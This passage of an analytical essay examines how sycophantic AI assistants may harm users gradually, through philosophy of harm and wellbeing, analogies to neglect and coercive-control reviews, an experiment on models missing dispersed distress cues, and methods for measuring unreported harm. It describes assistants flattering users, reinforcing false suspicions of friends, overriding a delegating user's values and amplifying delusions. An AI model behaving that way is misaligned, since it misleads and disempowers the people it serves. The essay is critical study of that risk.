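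Comparing an act with whatever the agent would have done instead has a different flaw. In an example that Immerman discusses, an angry man chokes a philosopher, and only his anger-management training stops him from dismembering his victim. The choking leaves the philosopher better off than the likely alternative, but it is obviously a harm. A provider would make the same mistake if it defended a flattering model on the grounds that it had nearly released a worse one.

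Immerman therefore proposes asking whether the person is worse off than if the agent had done nothing to them. By this test the assistant in the table did no harm, because the user would have had only one evening without it. It helped less than a better assistant would have. Immerman accepts that failing to help can be very wrong, as when an owner neglects a dog, so the provider could still be at fault. The comparison with the better assistant is also more useful when a provider is choosing between two versions of a model, since offering no assistant isn't an option.

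Even "doing nothing" can be hard to define. If the user would otherwise have gone to the rival app, the provider's doing nothing leads to zero evenings. Immerman counts what other people would have done, which is why the push in front of the car is a benefit. But the same reasoning implausibly implies that if every company offered a flattering assistant, none of them would harm a user who would otherwise have gone to an equally flattering competitor.

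Alastair Norcross avoids the problem by denying that acts harm people in any absolute sense. On his view, an act leaves someone worse off than one alternative and better off than another, and the context in which we discuss the act determines which alternative matters. Eggleston defends the standard account against him in *Some acts really harm*, and Carlson tentatively argues that building the contrast into the definition doesn't help much. Whoever is right, anyone who claims that an assistant harmed a contented user should say which alternative they are comparing it with. The three-week trial of sycophantic assistants included a group with a neutral assistant and a group with no assistant, so it could make two such comparisons.

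### Three theories of wellbeing

A solitary person might object to measuring wellbeing by evenings spent with friends. The counterfactual account doesn't specify what "better off" means. Its supporters regard this neutrality as an advantage, but *Harm* argues that it is illusory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* describes the three usual theories of what makes someone better off: hedonism, desire theories and objective-list theories.

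Hedonists hold that wellbeing is the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. On this view, if the user's calm evenings are more pleasant than the dinners would have been, the assistant has done them good, and being wrong about their friends does them no harm. But the user may still be harmed on this view if they would have enjoyed the dinners more, or if the calm won't last. *Optimising for Flourishing* (2026) cites Muldoon and Parke's observation that heavily dependent users may experience an update to a chatbot as a "traumatic event", and adds that expecting such changes may also make people anxious.

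Robert Nozick's experience machine is the best-known objection to hedonism. The machine would give you any experiences you liked, such as writing a great novel, and you wouldn't know you were attached to it. Many people would refuse to plug in because they want to write the novel, not just have the experience of writing it. The user's situation is less extreme, but they too are mistaken about something that matters to them. According to the encyclopedia, this example alone isn't enough reason to dismiss hedonism, because the intuitions behind it may be unreliable.

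Desire theorists think that people are better off when they get what they want. On the simplest version of this view, a user who wants reassurance each night benefits each time they receive it. Parfit showed why adding up satisfied desires is a mistake. He imagined a free, always available drug that gives no pleasure but causes a strong craving every morning, and suffering if the craving goes unmet. Taking it would satisfy thousands of desires, but nobody has reason to start. An assistant that made a user crave reassurance and then supplied it would do equally well if we counted only satisfied desires.

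Many desire theorists give priority to global desires, which concern the shape of a whole life. If a user wants above all to keep old friends, an assistant may have harmed that user even if it satisfied all of their smaller wishes. According to *Life satisfaction theories*, a working paper from the Happier Lives Institute, judging wellbeing by people's satisfaction with their lives is a version of this view. A thumbs-up expresses satisfaction with a single reply, which is much narrower than satisfaction with one's life.

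Global desires can also rest on ignorance. The encyclopedia describes an orphan raised in a monastery who chooses to remain a monk because he has no idea what being a cook or a gardener would be like. Because of such cases, some philosophers count only the desires a person would have if fully informed. A user who learned that the friends were loyal would probably want the dinners back. But on the encyclopedia's account, a desire theorist can count only desires the person actually has. If the user has entirely stopped wanting friends, giving the friends back would not benefit the user, at least until the user wanted friends again.

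Objective-list theorists hold that some things, such as friendship and knowledge, are good for people whether or not they want them. On this view, a user who has lost some of both is worse off, however content they feel. Critics call this elitist. Hybrid theorists reply that friendship benefits a person only if they enjoy it or want it, so missed dinners with friends matter if the user would have enjoyed them.

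The theories diverge again if we suppose the friends are unreliable. A hedonist would still count only the user's pleasures and pains. A fully informed user might now prefer to stay away from the friends, and an objective-list theorist would have to weigh the loss of company against the value of a true belief about them.

### Wanting what is on offer

Breakey, in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight*, defines adaptive preferences as those people form in response to their circumstances and opportunities, typically by scaling back their desires to what is probable or possible. The fox in Aesop's fable does this when it decides that the grapes it can't reach are sour. Jon Elster argued that such preferences are not autonomous. Many writers cite them as a reason not to equate wellbeing with happiness, according to LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*.

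Adaptation is a problem for satisfaction surveys because satisfaction depends partly on the gap between what people have and what they want. At the start of the year, the user wanted four evenings with friends and had four, but by the end they wanted only two and had two. If a researcher asked at both points whether they were satisfied with their social life, they would say yes each time, despite spending half as many evenings with friends by the end of the year.

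The more often harmed users say they are satisfied, the less we can learn from a satisfied answer. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an assistant harms one user in ten and that 90% of the unharmed users say they are satisfied. If only 30% of the harmed users say so, the chance that a satisfied user has been harmed is about 4%, compared with 10% for all users. If adaptation raises that 30% to 85%, the chance is about 9.5%, so a satisfied answer is almost no evidence that the user is unharmed.

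In the usual examples of adaptive preferences, poverty or custom closes off the alternatives. The user's friends are still available, but calling them may have become less appealing compared with using an assistant that never disagrees. People given a sycophantic assistant for three weeks had a slightly weaker preference for advice from friends and family over the assistant's. Some of them may have lowered their expectations of people, but others may have just discovered that they liked the assistant.

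Adjusting one's desires can be sensible. A runner with a ruined knee who learns to love swimming is better off for it. Elster distinguished adaptation that happens without a person noticing from "character planning", in which someone deliberately changes what they want, as when a widower sets out to enjoy living alone. So evidence that a user has adapted is a reason to give their satisfaction less weight, but it isn't evidence of harm. The philosopher Terlazzo warns that a theory of adaptive preferences can be disrespectful to the people whose preferences it describes.

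### Beliefs, values and actions

Sharma and colleagues offer a standard that depends on neither contentment nor a list of goods. Their term for falling short of it is "situational disempowerment", which comes in degrees. A person is more disempowered:

1. the less accurate their picture of the world is;
2. the less their judgments about what matters reflect their own values;
3. the more their actions, or actions taken on their behalf, conflict with those values.

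They use "values" to mean deep guiding principles that apply across many situations, and they think each person has to discover their own. They give the example of someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant might lead this person to falsely believe that the forest is scrubland. It might press them into ranking economic needs above the forest when they don't really see it that way. Or it might draft a public comment that misstates a view they still hold.

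The contented user meets the first condition because they are wrong about their friends. The user could still sincerely value friendship and act sensibly given what they believe. Sharma and colleagues allow for this combination, and their definition explains what may be wrong with the user's situation even if not everyone needs friends.

Someone who knowingly hands over decisions is a harder case. A translator with two small children might let an assistant plan her meals, pick her clothes and answer her invitations. She knows that it makes mistakes, but she would rather save her attention for her work and her children. Her beliefs are accurate and the arrangement serves her own priorities, so she is not disempowered, even though she decides very little. Sharma and colleagues say explicitly that deference isn't a problem in itself, and mention children who defer to parents and adults who enter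 relationships in which they give up authority.

She does have high disempowerment potential, because the assistant controls so much. Sharma and colleagues compare this to a doctor, who controls a patient's access to medicine and much of what the patient understands about their own health. Whether the patient loses out depends on whether the doctor does what the patient would consider best. Suppose the assistant turns down an invitation to her oldest friend's fiftieth birthday because the journey would take a weekend. She agreed to delegate, but not to everything the assistant then does. She would have gone to the party, so declining is at odds with her values, and she may never hear about it.

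Suppose that after a year she tells people efficiency matters more to her than seeing friends. She may have worked this out for herself or absorbed it from a system that optimised her calendar. Parents, books and colleagues also shape what people value, so outside influence alone doesn't make a value inauthentic. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that a transcript usually doesn't reveal a person's authentic values.

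Under this definition, a user can also be disempowered without being harmed. Everyone has some false beliefs, and most of them do no damage. Sharma and colleagues call an interaction disempowering to the extent that it moves the user along one of the three dimensions, which again raises the question of what to compare the outcome with. A user whose beliefs were already becoming less accurate might have ended up further from the truth without the assistant, like the patient whose treatment slowed the disease.

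### Later regret

Sharma and colleagues chose their three conditions partly because a failure in any of them can lead people to do things they later regret. They also treat regret as a sign that the harm has actually happened, as when a user returns to say "I can't believe I listened to what you said". Regret is an attractive test because it lets users judge their own lives once they know how things turned out, so no outsider has to say what a good life looks like.

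But the test fails if the person never finds out. The user who thinks their friends are untrustworthy has no reason to call them and check, and the longer they stay away, the less evidence they see against that belief. In the Claude conversations, most users who had acted on distorted beliefs still held them. Sharma and colleagues compare such cases to people who "lose themselves" in a relationship and recognise it only years later. Some people never recognise it, and someone whose desires have adapted may not miss the lost dinners. A user who does have doubts might raise them with the same assistant.

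People also regret things for reasons unrelated to harm. Two users might send the same message, drafted by the same assistant, to end an unhappy relationship. One then meets someone new, while the other spends a lonely winter and may regret the message, although it was accurate and said what they wanted to say. A new partner who is jealous of the assistant could also talk a user into regretting years of use that did them good.

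A lack of regret can be equally misleading. Suppose a user loses their friends by following an assistant's bad advice, joins a walking group out of loneliness and meets their future spouse there. They may be glad of everything that led to the marriage, including the advice, but that doesn't make the advice good.

We could ask instead whether the user would regret the year if they knew everything relevant about it. This covers users who never find out, but it turns the regret test into a version of the informed-desire theory. Someone has to decide what is relevant and predict how the user would react, so the user is no longer the only judge of whether they were harmed.

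### The case for leaving people alone

An anti-paternalist will find much of this alarming, because adults often choose comfort over truth and guidance over independence, and we usually let them. A patient may ask the surgeon not to describe the operation, a nun vows obedience, and some people watch undemanding television every night for decades. If a contented user prefers an agreeable assistant to argumentative friends, it is hard to see why that preference needs more justification than those choices do.

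Outsiders are also poor judges of unusual lives because they imagine living them with their own tastes and history. John Rawls imagined a brilliant mathematician who understands all her options and chooses to spend her life counting blades of grass. Some philosophers think this may be the best life for her if she is well informed and not ill. A reviewer who sees only a transcript knows far less about the user than Rawls tells us about the mathematician.

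Appealing to adaptive preferences strengthens the anti-paternalist's worry. If a reviewer treats complaints as evidence of harm and contentment as evidence of adaptation, nothing the user says can count in the assistant's favour. People have often dismissed testimony in this way, by saying that the speaker doesn't know what is good for them.

Correctly judging that someone is worse off doesn't justify interfering. Tahzib's *What is the explanatory role of the harm principle* describes that principle as allowing the state to interfere with people's choices only if those choices harm or risk harming others. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, someone can hold a very elitist view of wellbeing and still oppose all paternalism. Autonomy may also be one of the goods that make up wellbeing, in which case overriding a user's choice damages the wellbeing it was supposed to protect.

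It also matters who interferes. *Positive Alignment* (2026), which argues for designing AI to help people flourish, asks who would specify the values and how users would consent, and warns of "homogenized moralizing". A provider that nudged millions of people towards its own idea of a rich social life would have enormous influence over how they live. Sharma and colleagues share this worry. They think an assistant that replaces users' value judgments with its own risks disempowering them, even if its intentions are good.

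### Endorsing the whole pattern

These arguments are stronger against forbidding someone to use an assistant than against asking a provider to change how the assistant behaves. The harm principle protects people's choices about their own lives, but the provider is a second party whose system helped create the user's false belief. Training the assistant to ask about the friends' side of a quarrel leaves the user free to avoid them.

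The anti-paternalist can answer that the user consented to the conversations, and consent normally makes a great difference. But the user consented to one conversation at a time, much as the self-torturer agreed to each turn of the dial. Nobody asked whether they wanted a year in which an assistant took their side sixty times and their friends gradually disappeared from their life. Liking every reply doesn't mean a user would approve of the year as a whole, and they might be glad of a year in which many replies irritated them.

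A better test is therefore whether the user endorses the pattern once they understand it. They would need to know roughly how often the assistant had agreed with them, how little it had heard from anyone else, and how their life had changed. They would also need a chance to try a realistic alternative, because the orphan monk could read a description of gardening and still not know whether he would like it. For the user, that might be a month with a less agreeable assistant and a few Thursday dinners. It would help if someone other than the assistant asked the question, when the user wasn't upset.

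The translator would probably pass. She already knows that she delegates a lot, and she could review a list of the invitations the assistant had declined. If the list included her friend's birthday, she could keep the arrangement but ask to answer close friends herself. The user who asks about trust might not pass, because an accurate summary would show them that they had never heard their friends' side.

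Their answer would still be imperfect evidence. Adapted desires can persist through a month's trial, and a summary could steer the user by stressing either the lost dinners or the peaceful evenings. Some people would also rather not look, and making the review compulsory would be paternalistic. Sharma and colleagues suggest a lighter measure, having the assistant check in from time to time, as people in a relationship might. A user could ignore the question, but an assistant that has learned to please may ask it in a way that invites a yes.

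If the user has seen the whole pattern, has tried the dinners again and still prefers the assistant, the anti-paternalist has a very strong case. An objective-list theorist could still think the user is missing something valuable and tell them so. The provider would still be wrong to mislead the user about their friends.

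## Recognising a harmful pattern across conversations

A reviewer who checks the sixty replies in the trust example one at a time may pass them all, partly because the fault is an omission. The assistant doesn't have to ask an upset user how the friend saw the quarrel in any single reply, and on a bad evening the question might be tactless. But if it never asks in sixty replies, it has left out something the user needed, and the reviewer won't see that in any one transcript.

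A reviewer who suspects the assistant of taking the user's side too readily also learns very little from one reply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one assistant in a hundred is sycophantic, that a sycophantic assistant sides with the user in 90% of quarrels, and that a fair one does so in 50%. Seeing the assistant side with the user once raises the probability that it is sycophantic from 1% to only about 1.8%. But each further quarrel in which it sides with the user multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.5, or 1.8. After ten quarrels out of ten, the odds are

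$$\frac{1}{99} \times 1.8^{10} \approx 3.6$$

or a probability of about 78%, although the tenth reply may be no worse than the first. The calculation assumes ten separate quarrels. If the user describes the same quarrel ten times and is in the right, a fair assistant would also agree ten times, so the reviewer has to know what the conversations were about before counting them.

### Persistent neglect of children

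Social workers face a similar problem, since one missed meal or clinic appointment seldom shows that a child is in danger. Official guidance for England in 2010 defined neglect as a "persistent failure" to meet a child's basic needs. In *Neglect and Serious Case Reviews*, Brandon, Bailey and colleagues (2013) used 645 serious case reviews from 2005 to 2011 to examine how such failures can end in death or grave harm. Local agencies hold these reviews after a child's death or serious injury when they know or suspect abuse or neglect.

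Of the 645 children, 101 (16%) had been on an official protection plan for neglect at some point. *Neglect and Serious Case Reviews*, a short briefing on the study from the Centre for Research on Children and Families, says the researchers also searched the case histories in 139 reviews from 2009 to 2011 for signs such as malnutrition, repeated missed appointments and inadequate clothing. They found neglect in 83 of these cases (60%), and in most of them nobody had formally recognised it.

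Professionals had often seen some of the signs. In some families, staff who had once worried about violence forgot the worry as they came to think of the case as "only neglect". When many agencies were involved, sometimes nobody combined their information. Isolation also hid the worst harm. None of the six children who died of extreme deprivation, mostly starvation, had ever had a protection plan, and families in the malnutrition cases had almost no contact with any agency by the end. Similarly, a user who stops seeing friends loses the people most likely to notice a change.

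Because the study starts from cases that ended terribly, it can't show how often the same signs lead to disaster. Brandon and colleagues stress that in most similar cases the signs don't, and that the findings are not a checklist for predicting deaths.

### Domestic abuse checklists and coercive control

Professionals who deal with domestic abuse in the UK use a checklist called DASH. According to The Week's *Dash*, it has 27 mainly yes-or-no questions for the victim, such as whether the abuse is getting worse. Fourteen or more yes answers normally lead to a referral to a meeting where several agencies share what they know.

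Counting yes answers can miss escalating abuse. The *Dash risk checklist* from SafeLives, the charity that helped develop DASH, therefore allows a referral after repeated police callouts, commonly three or more in twelve months, even if the victim gave few yes answers. SafeLives' *DASH resources* explain that professionals can also refer someone on their own judgement when the victim can't disclose enough to reach the usual threshold. The charity's *DASH Risk Indicator Checklist for Scottish Professionals* warns against treating the result as a definitive assessment and recommends reviewing it after any new incident.

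Even a good checklist fails if professionals start afresh with each assessment. Peart and colleagues cite a Home Office analysis of reviews held after domestic homicides. In six of the reviews, practitioners said they might have judged the risk differently if they had considered earlier assessments together. In some cases, each police assessment covered only the incident just reported.

In England and Wales, a pattern of behaviour can itself be a crime. Under section 76 of the *Serious Crime Act 2015*, a person commits an offence by "repeatedly or continuously" behaving in a controlling or coercive way towards someone they are personally connected to, if the behaviour has a serious effect on the victim and the person knows or ought to know that it will. The effect is serious if the victim fears violence on at least two occasions, or suffers serious alarm or distress that substantially disrupts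 their daily life. According to smb.london's *Controlling Coercive Behaviour* (2021), the offence was a response to a 2013 government definition of domestic violence that covered "any incident or pattern of incidents".

According to the practice summary *Controlling or coercive behaviour in an intimate or family relationship*, a single act does not meet the legal threshold, and neither do acts several years apart, though the law sets no exact timeframe. A man who texts his girlfriend to ask where she is may just be worried about her. If he texts every hour, checks her spending and sulks whenever she sees her friends, the same text is part of how he controls her.

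### What carries over to assistants

The most useful lesson for reviewing assistants is to keep each user's history together. A provider may be better placed to do this than a social worker, because it can hold all of a user's conversations, while a child's history may be split among a school, a clinic and the police. But a user's history is also split if they switch between three apps.

Reviewers could also borrow the idea behind DASH's escalation rule and look more closely when a mild sign recurs for months, even if no single conversation seems alarming. A fixed total would work less well, since someone can message an assistant every day for years without coming to harm. For the same reason, it is useful to consider effects on the person's daily life, as the Act does, as well as how often something occurred.

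The comparison is weaker on responsibility. Neglect and coercive control usually involve an identifiable parent or partner, whom a social worker can visit and a court can question. An assistant is not such a person, and perhaps nobody at the provider has read the conversations. The coercive control offence couldn't apply to an assistant, because it covers only partners, former partners, relatives and people who share a child. It also depends on what a person knew or should have known, and whose knowledge or intentions would count for an assistant is a separate question.

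Missing meals is bad for a child, and few people want a partner to search their phone, so it is worrying when either happens repeatedly. Repeated comfort from an AI assistant is not worrying in itself. Health visitors and police officers can also meet the person and see the home, whereas a reviewer with only transcripts has to rely on what the user chose to type.

### The Oxford safeguarding experiment

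Peart and colleagues at the Oxford Internet Institute tested whether assistants can connect signs of distress scattered through a conversation. They worked with three mental health support workers from the same London service to develop nine scenarios, which cover depression, psychosis and domestic abuse, each at three levels of seriousness. Each scenario contains five cues, passing remarks that individually fall short of a crisis but are worrying together. In the mildest depression scenario, the user mentions keeping to themselves, struggling to focus, not being very hungry, not being bothered with much and not sleeping well.

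The cues appear in an everyday conversation in which a young person wants help replying to a friend, captioning holiday photos, cooking with pasta and an egg, budgeting and planning a weekend away. The concentrated version has all five cues in the 21st message, while the dispersed version has one in each of messages 1, 6, 11, 16 and 21. The user's other messages are identical. In June and July 2026 the researchers tested six models in more than 7,400 conversations, some of which had no cues, and graded each reply to message 21.

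The five grades, from weakest to strongest, were no acknowledgement of the distress, sympathy alone, a gentle suggestion to seek support, a firm instruction to seek it, and putting the user's safety before the task. Two of the support workers independently chose the response they would expect in both versions of each scenario. They agreed in 15 of 18 cases, and the researchers used the weaker of the two choices in the other three. A reply met the standard if it was at least as strong as the expected response.

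| Model | Met standard, concentrated | Met standard, dispersed | At least gently suggested support, dispersed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 3% | 71% |
| Grok 4.3 | 41% | 3% | 31% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 39% | 6% | 68% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26% | 4% | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68% | 59% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97% | 87% | 99% |

Spreading out the cues barely changed what the support workers expected. Only one chose a weaker response, and only for the most serious depression scenario. In the 97% of conversations where GPT-5.5 fell short of the workers' expectations, it usually still suggested some support, but less firmly than they wanted. The share of Grok 4.3's replies that didn't acknowledge the distress at all rose from 1% to 57% when the cues were dispersed.

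The design isolates the effect of disclosing distress in one message rather than spreading it out, because the disclosures and the surrounding conversation stay nearly the same. In the original test, the researchers slightly edited the concentrated cues to read like one natural message. They then repeated the test using the exact wording of the dispersed cues, and finished the runs in November 2026. All six models still responded more weakly to dispersed cues. The gap narrowed somewhat for Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5, so the editing may explain part of the original gap for those two models.

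The grading method leaves some doubt about the size of the problem. The researchers graded only the reply to message 21, so a model that had urged the user to see a doctor at message 11 and didn't repeat itself would count as failing. Four of the dispersed cues were at least five messages old by then, so a low score doesn't show whether a model failed to connect the cues or just gave most weight to the latest message. A model that answered every remark with an urgent warning would have met the standard every time. Peart and colleagues recommend that future tests include harmless remarks, such as a mention of one late night, to catch unnecessary interruptions.

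The scripted user couldn't react to the model either. If a model responded to the cue in message 6 by asking whether the user was all right, the user still gave the scripted reply that there were three photos, of a beach and a sunset. A real person might have said more, or told the assistant not to ask.

Only two people set the standard, and others might have set a different one. Peart and colleagues cite another study in which three psychiatrists rated 360 replies and agreed poorly, because they differed on whether to prioritise safety, engagement or cultural context. The 7,400 conversations are repeated runs of a few scenarios, all in English and in one young person's voice, so they are better evidence of how consistently each model behaves than of how different users would fare.

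Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the replies, and its developer also made the two best-scoring models. Favouritism is unlikely to explain such large differences, though, because a researcher who graded 80 replies without knowing which version they came from agreed closely with Claude's grades. The models ran with reasoning switched off and without the instructions, memory and safety filters that providers add to their products, so the products may do better or worse. A single 21-turn conversation also can't show how the products would respond to the same cues over several weeks.

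### Missing a decline and contributing to it

The user's messages were scripted, so the models' replies couldn't make the user worse. The experiment therefore tested whether the models detected a decline, not whether they contributed to one. Suppose a man whose mother is dying asks an assistant for recipes, and mentions over a month that he is eating less and less. An assistant that only supplies more recipes has missed his decline but hasn't caused it. In the trust example, the assistant gives the user new reasons to suspect their friends, so it may be contributing to a decline. It might do this without missing any sign of distress, because the user may seem calmer and more certain each week.

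Better detection could help the grieving man, but a helpline number wouldn't undo the assistant's effect on the user who asks about trust. A reviewer can show that an assistant missed a user's decline by comparing its replies with what a competent person would have noticed. To show that the assistant contributed to the decline, the reviewer needs evidence of how the user would have fared otherwise.

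Whether an assistant should look for signs of decline at all is debatable, since someone who wants a recipe may not want questions about their health. Peart and colleagues suggest an optional mode that users could switch on after learning that the assistant would store what they said about their wellbeing. An assistant can stop encouraging groundless suspicion whether or not the user has switched on such a mode.

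### From final replies to trajectories

*It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (Morrin et al., 2026), a viewpoint article in JMIR Mental Health, argues that evaluators should judge the whole dialogue, because risk often builds up over a long exchange and a grade for the last message can't show where it began. The article compares grading only risky endpoints to aiming alcohol programmes only at people who are visibly jaundiced. It recommends that evaluators report how a model's replies change from turn to turn, including when it first confirms a doubtful belief, whether it challenges contradictions and how long its safety interventions last.

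Suppose two models both endorse a user's delusion at turn 12. One has been encouraging it since turn 3, while the other questioned it until turn 11. They would get the same grade for the last reply, but a developer would need to fix a different fault in each.

Morrin also argues that transcripts are not enough, because two people can write similar words in very different states of mind. Researchers should ask users after a conversation how certain they feel, whether they would consider evidence against their view, how agitated they are and how strongly they want to continue. They should then follow up on the users' sleep and behaviour. For the user who asks about trust, researchers might ask before and after a conversation how sure they are that the friend meant to hurt them.

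The article is an argument, not a new study, and it draws partly on news reports and disputed allegations about severe cases, so it can't establish how many users are on such a path.

Evaluators have begun to test longer conversations. Morrin describes psychosis-bench, which one of the article's co-authors helped create. In its 12-turn scenarios, an AI judge tracks whether a model's replies counter, continue or amplify a delusion, whether they help with something harmful and whether they offer a safety intervention. SIM-VAIL simulates users with one of five vulnerabilities, such as mania or insecure attachment, and one of six aims, such as getting a belief confirmed. It scores up to ten turns individually and together. In OpenAI's 40-turn test of conversations about suicide and self-harm, the August 2025 version of GPT-5 gave fewer desirable replies as the conversation grew longer, while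 the October version was more stable.

These tests make conversations longer but don't spread them over days. Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term Measurements*, point out that someone who raises signs of depression ten times in one conversation may just be exploring the subject. If the same signs appear in ten weekly sessions, they may indicate a more serious problem, even though the amount of text is similar. An assistant that judged time by the amount of text might treat the two users alike. Between sessions a person may also change jobs, lose a parent or make up with a friend, and whoever designs a simulation has to invent these events.

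Simulated users let researchers study dangerous conversations without exposing anyone to them. But Mitchell and colleagues warn that most simulations cover only a few sessions, become less realistic as they get longer and can rely on stereotypes. A model playing a lonely user may portray increasing loneliness because that is how such stories usually go. Randomised trials with real people can show cause and effect, but they usually last only weeks, and participants may behave differently because they know they are being observed. Logs of real conversations capture more natural behaviour, but they can't establish causes by themselves, and providers hold most of the logs. Researchers could use simulations to find a worrying behaviour, then test a mild form of it in a trial that includes breaks between sessions.

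### A checklist for the trust example

Suppose the user who asks about trust lets a reviewer read a year of conversations. The reviewer should decide in advance what would count as a harmful change, because someone who already knows how a long record ends can easily find a story of decline in it. The reviewer should also keep the dates and note which model wrote each reply.

1. In which direction has the user changed? In January the user might ask whether one friend was annoyed, and by November take it for granted that all of them lie. The reviewer should compare several conversations from each period, since one bad week proves little. If the user's certainty rises and falls with events, or the user increasingly considers other explanations, that is evidence against a harmful pattern.

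2. Has the assistant displaced other people? The reviewer could check whether the user still goes to the Thursday dinners, still asks anyone else for advice, and now messages the assistant at times once spent with friends. People don't tell an assistant everything, so a friend who disappears from the transcripts may still be at dinner every week. The reviewer would have to ask the user.

3. Which chances to correct the account did the assistant miss? The friend might have apologised in March and sent an invitation in May. The reviewer should check whether the assistant pointed out that these facts didn't fit the user's account, and how often it asked for the friend's side. It is only fair to judge each reply by what the user had told the assistant so far. The reviewer should also record any challenges that the user rejected, and separate replies that introduced new suspicions from those that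 merely let old ones pass.

4. What else could explain the change? The friends may really be unreliable, or the user may have become depressed, moved away or started using another app. Timing can help to separate these explanations. If the distrust was already growing before the first conversation, or grew just as fast during a month without the assistant, the assistant probably wasn't the main cause. If it grew faster after an update that made the model more agreeable, and slowed when the provider reversed the update, the case against the assistant is stronger.

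## Measuring harm that nobody reports

A reviewer can read through a year of conversations only if someone shares them, and the user who asks about trust has no reason to. Companies usually learn about faulty products from customer complaints. Complaints about cumulative harm could stay close to zero whether the harm was rare or common, so researchers have to look for it in other ways.

### Why complaints miss most cases

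When a change takes months, people have no single event to report. Mills Rodrigo (2026), in *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health*, reports that the psychiatrist Marlynn Wei calls one such change "relational drift". People start using a chatbot for work or errands and gradually begin asking it about their lives. They never decide to confide in the chatbot, and may not connect their loneliness with using it.

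Friends and relatives might notice the harm, but they rarely see the conversations. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl whose parents took her to hospital because she had not slept for a week and was having delusions and hallucinations. They had confiscated her phone and found thousands of chatbot messages going back three months. The chatbot had told her that someone she liked returned her feelings, and its answers about past lives suggested that she had supernatural powers. She also had a fever and cold symptoms, so the chatbot may not have caused her illness.

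A person in psychosis is in no condition to file a report. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old man with a first episode of psychosis who came to spend most evenings alone with an AI chatbot. It was his parents who told doctors that he had become secretive. Even when patients talk to a doctor, some mention the chatbot but not what they told it, according to *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of research on psychiatric patients and language models.

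Users who are well enough to complain may like what is happening, or dislike it and carry on without reporting it. In the Claude conversations that Sharma and colleagues studied, some people called the assistant their main or only emotional outlet. About half of them told Claude that this was a problem and kept doing it, but telling Claude isn't the same as reporting it to Anthropic.

Suppose an assistant harms 1,000 people. If 30% of them notice that they are worse off, 20% of those suspect the assistant, and 10% of those report it, the provider receives six complaints. If a television documentary then doubled the share who suspect the assistant, the provider would receive twelve complaints for the same amount of harm. Complaint counts are therefore an unreliable measure of how much harm occurs and how it changes over time.

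### What the alternatives can establish

Researchers and regulators have several other kinds of evidence, and each answers a different question.

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation logs | What users and the assistant wrote, and how often | What happened to users offline, and why |
| Surveys linked to logs | Whether people with certain conversations are doing better or worse | Which came first, and how people who refused to take part are doing |
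| Randomised trials | Whether one version of an assistant causes a change | Rare harms, and harms slower than the trial |
| Reports from families and clinicians | That a pattern can occur, and what it looks like | How common it is, and whether the assistant caused it |
| Regulators' inquiries | What a provider knew, measured and decided | Effects that the provider never measured |

Logs don't include anything the user doesn't type, and Mitchell and colleagues point out that people can be in a bad psychological state without voicing it. Some researchers therefore have a model estimate a person's score on a psychological questionnaire from their messages. Mitchell and colleagues consider these estimates weak approximations and warn that the underlying measures have a Western bias. Asking users directly, with permission to link their answers to their logs, avoids that guesswork but still yields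 only correlations. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, which covers 119 articles, reports that problematic chatbot use is associated with mental health symptoms, but the symptoms could be causing the use.

Randomisation solves that problem only for the variables researchers randomise. The four-week trial with 981 people didn't randomise how long participants talked to the assistant. People also drop out of long trials. If the people who leave are the ones who were spending more and more of their evenings with the assistant, those who remain will look fine.

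A regulator can open an inquiry without receiving a complaint. According to Ghana Guardian's *Over a Million People Each Week Display Worrying Indicators*, the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer-protection law, opened an inquiry into companies that develop chatbots, including OpenAI. It is examining how they assess and reduce possible harms to children and adolescents. Mills Rodrigo blames much of the public's ignorance on technology companies' deliberate opacity, and such an inquiry can obtain records that outsiders can't. But if a company has only counted conversations, the inquiry can obtain only those counts.

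### How a drug-safety signal differs from proof

Drug regulators have long dealt with harms that trials were too small or too short to find. Once a medicine is on sale, doctors, patients and manufacturers report suspected side effects, and nobody has to prove that the medicine was responsible. Analysts then look for a signal, such as a symptom that turns up unusually often in reports about one drug. A common measure is the proportional reporting ratio:

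$$\text{PRR} = \frac{a/(a+b)}{c/(c+d)}$$

Here $a$ is the number of reports about the drug that mention the symptom, $b$ is the number that don't, and $c$ and $d$ are the same counts for all other drugs. As an invented example for assistants, suppose 20 of 200 reports about one assistant mention delusions, compared with 40 of 2,000 reports about all the others. The shares are 10% and 2%, so the ratio is 5.

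If delusions were reported five times as often for one assistant as for others, that would be a good reason to investigate, but it wouldn't mean that the assistant makes delusions five times as likely. Newspapers may have linked this assistant to delusions and prompted families to report them, or people prone to delusions may prefer it. The reports also don't show how many people use each assistant without trouble. Investigators need a controlled study to find out whether the assistant is responsible. In 1999, reports of bowel obstruction in babies led US health officials to suspend use of a new rotavirus vaccine, and controlled studies then confirmed the link.

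Hospital records provide the closest thing to a signal of harm from AI assistants. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched the records of 215,712 patients who received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. They looked for AI-related words in notes from December 2022 to April 2026, kept patients with a diagnosis of psychosis, and read the matches. They judged that chatbot use had worsened psychosis in 28 patients, or 0.013% of those searched. In 18 patients the chatbot seemed to have amplified existing symptoms, and in three it seemed to have set off new symptoms in someone previously healthy. Seventeen of the 28 were having their first psychotic episode, compared with three of the 17 patients whose notes mentioned only ordinary chatbot use.

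Clinicians documented 24 of the 28 cases after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. The months after the release make up about 57% of the study period, so a steady rate would have put about 16 cases there. The model became known for sycophancy, which could have contributed to the excess. But more people were also using chatbots by then, and clinicians who had read about "AI psychosis" may have started to ask about them. Bergson and colleagues say that their design can't establish causation, and they list ascertainment bias among its limits. The count depends on who looks for cases and how, and it includes only patients whose clinicians recorded their chatbot use.

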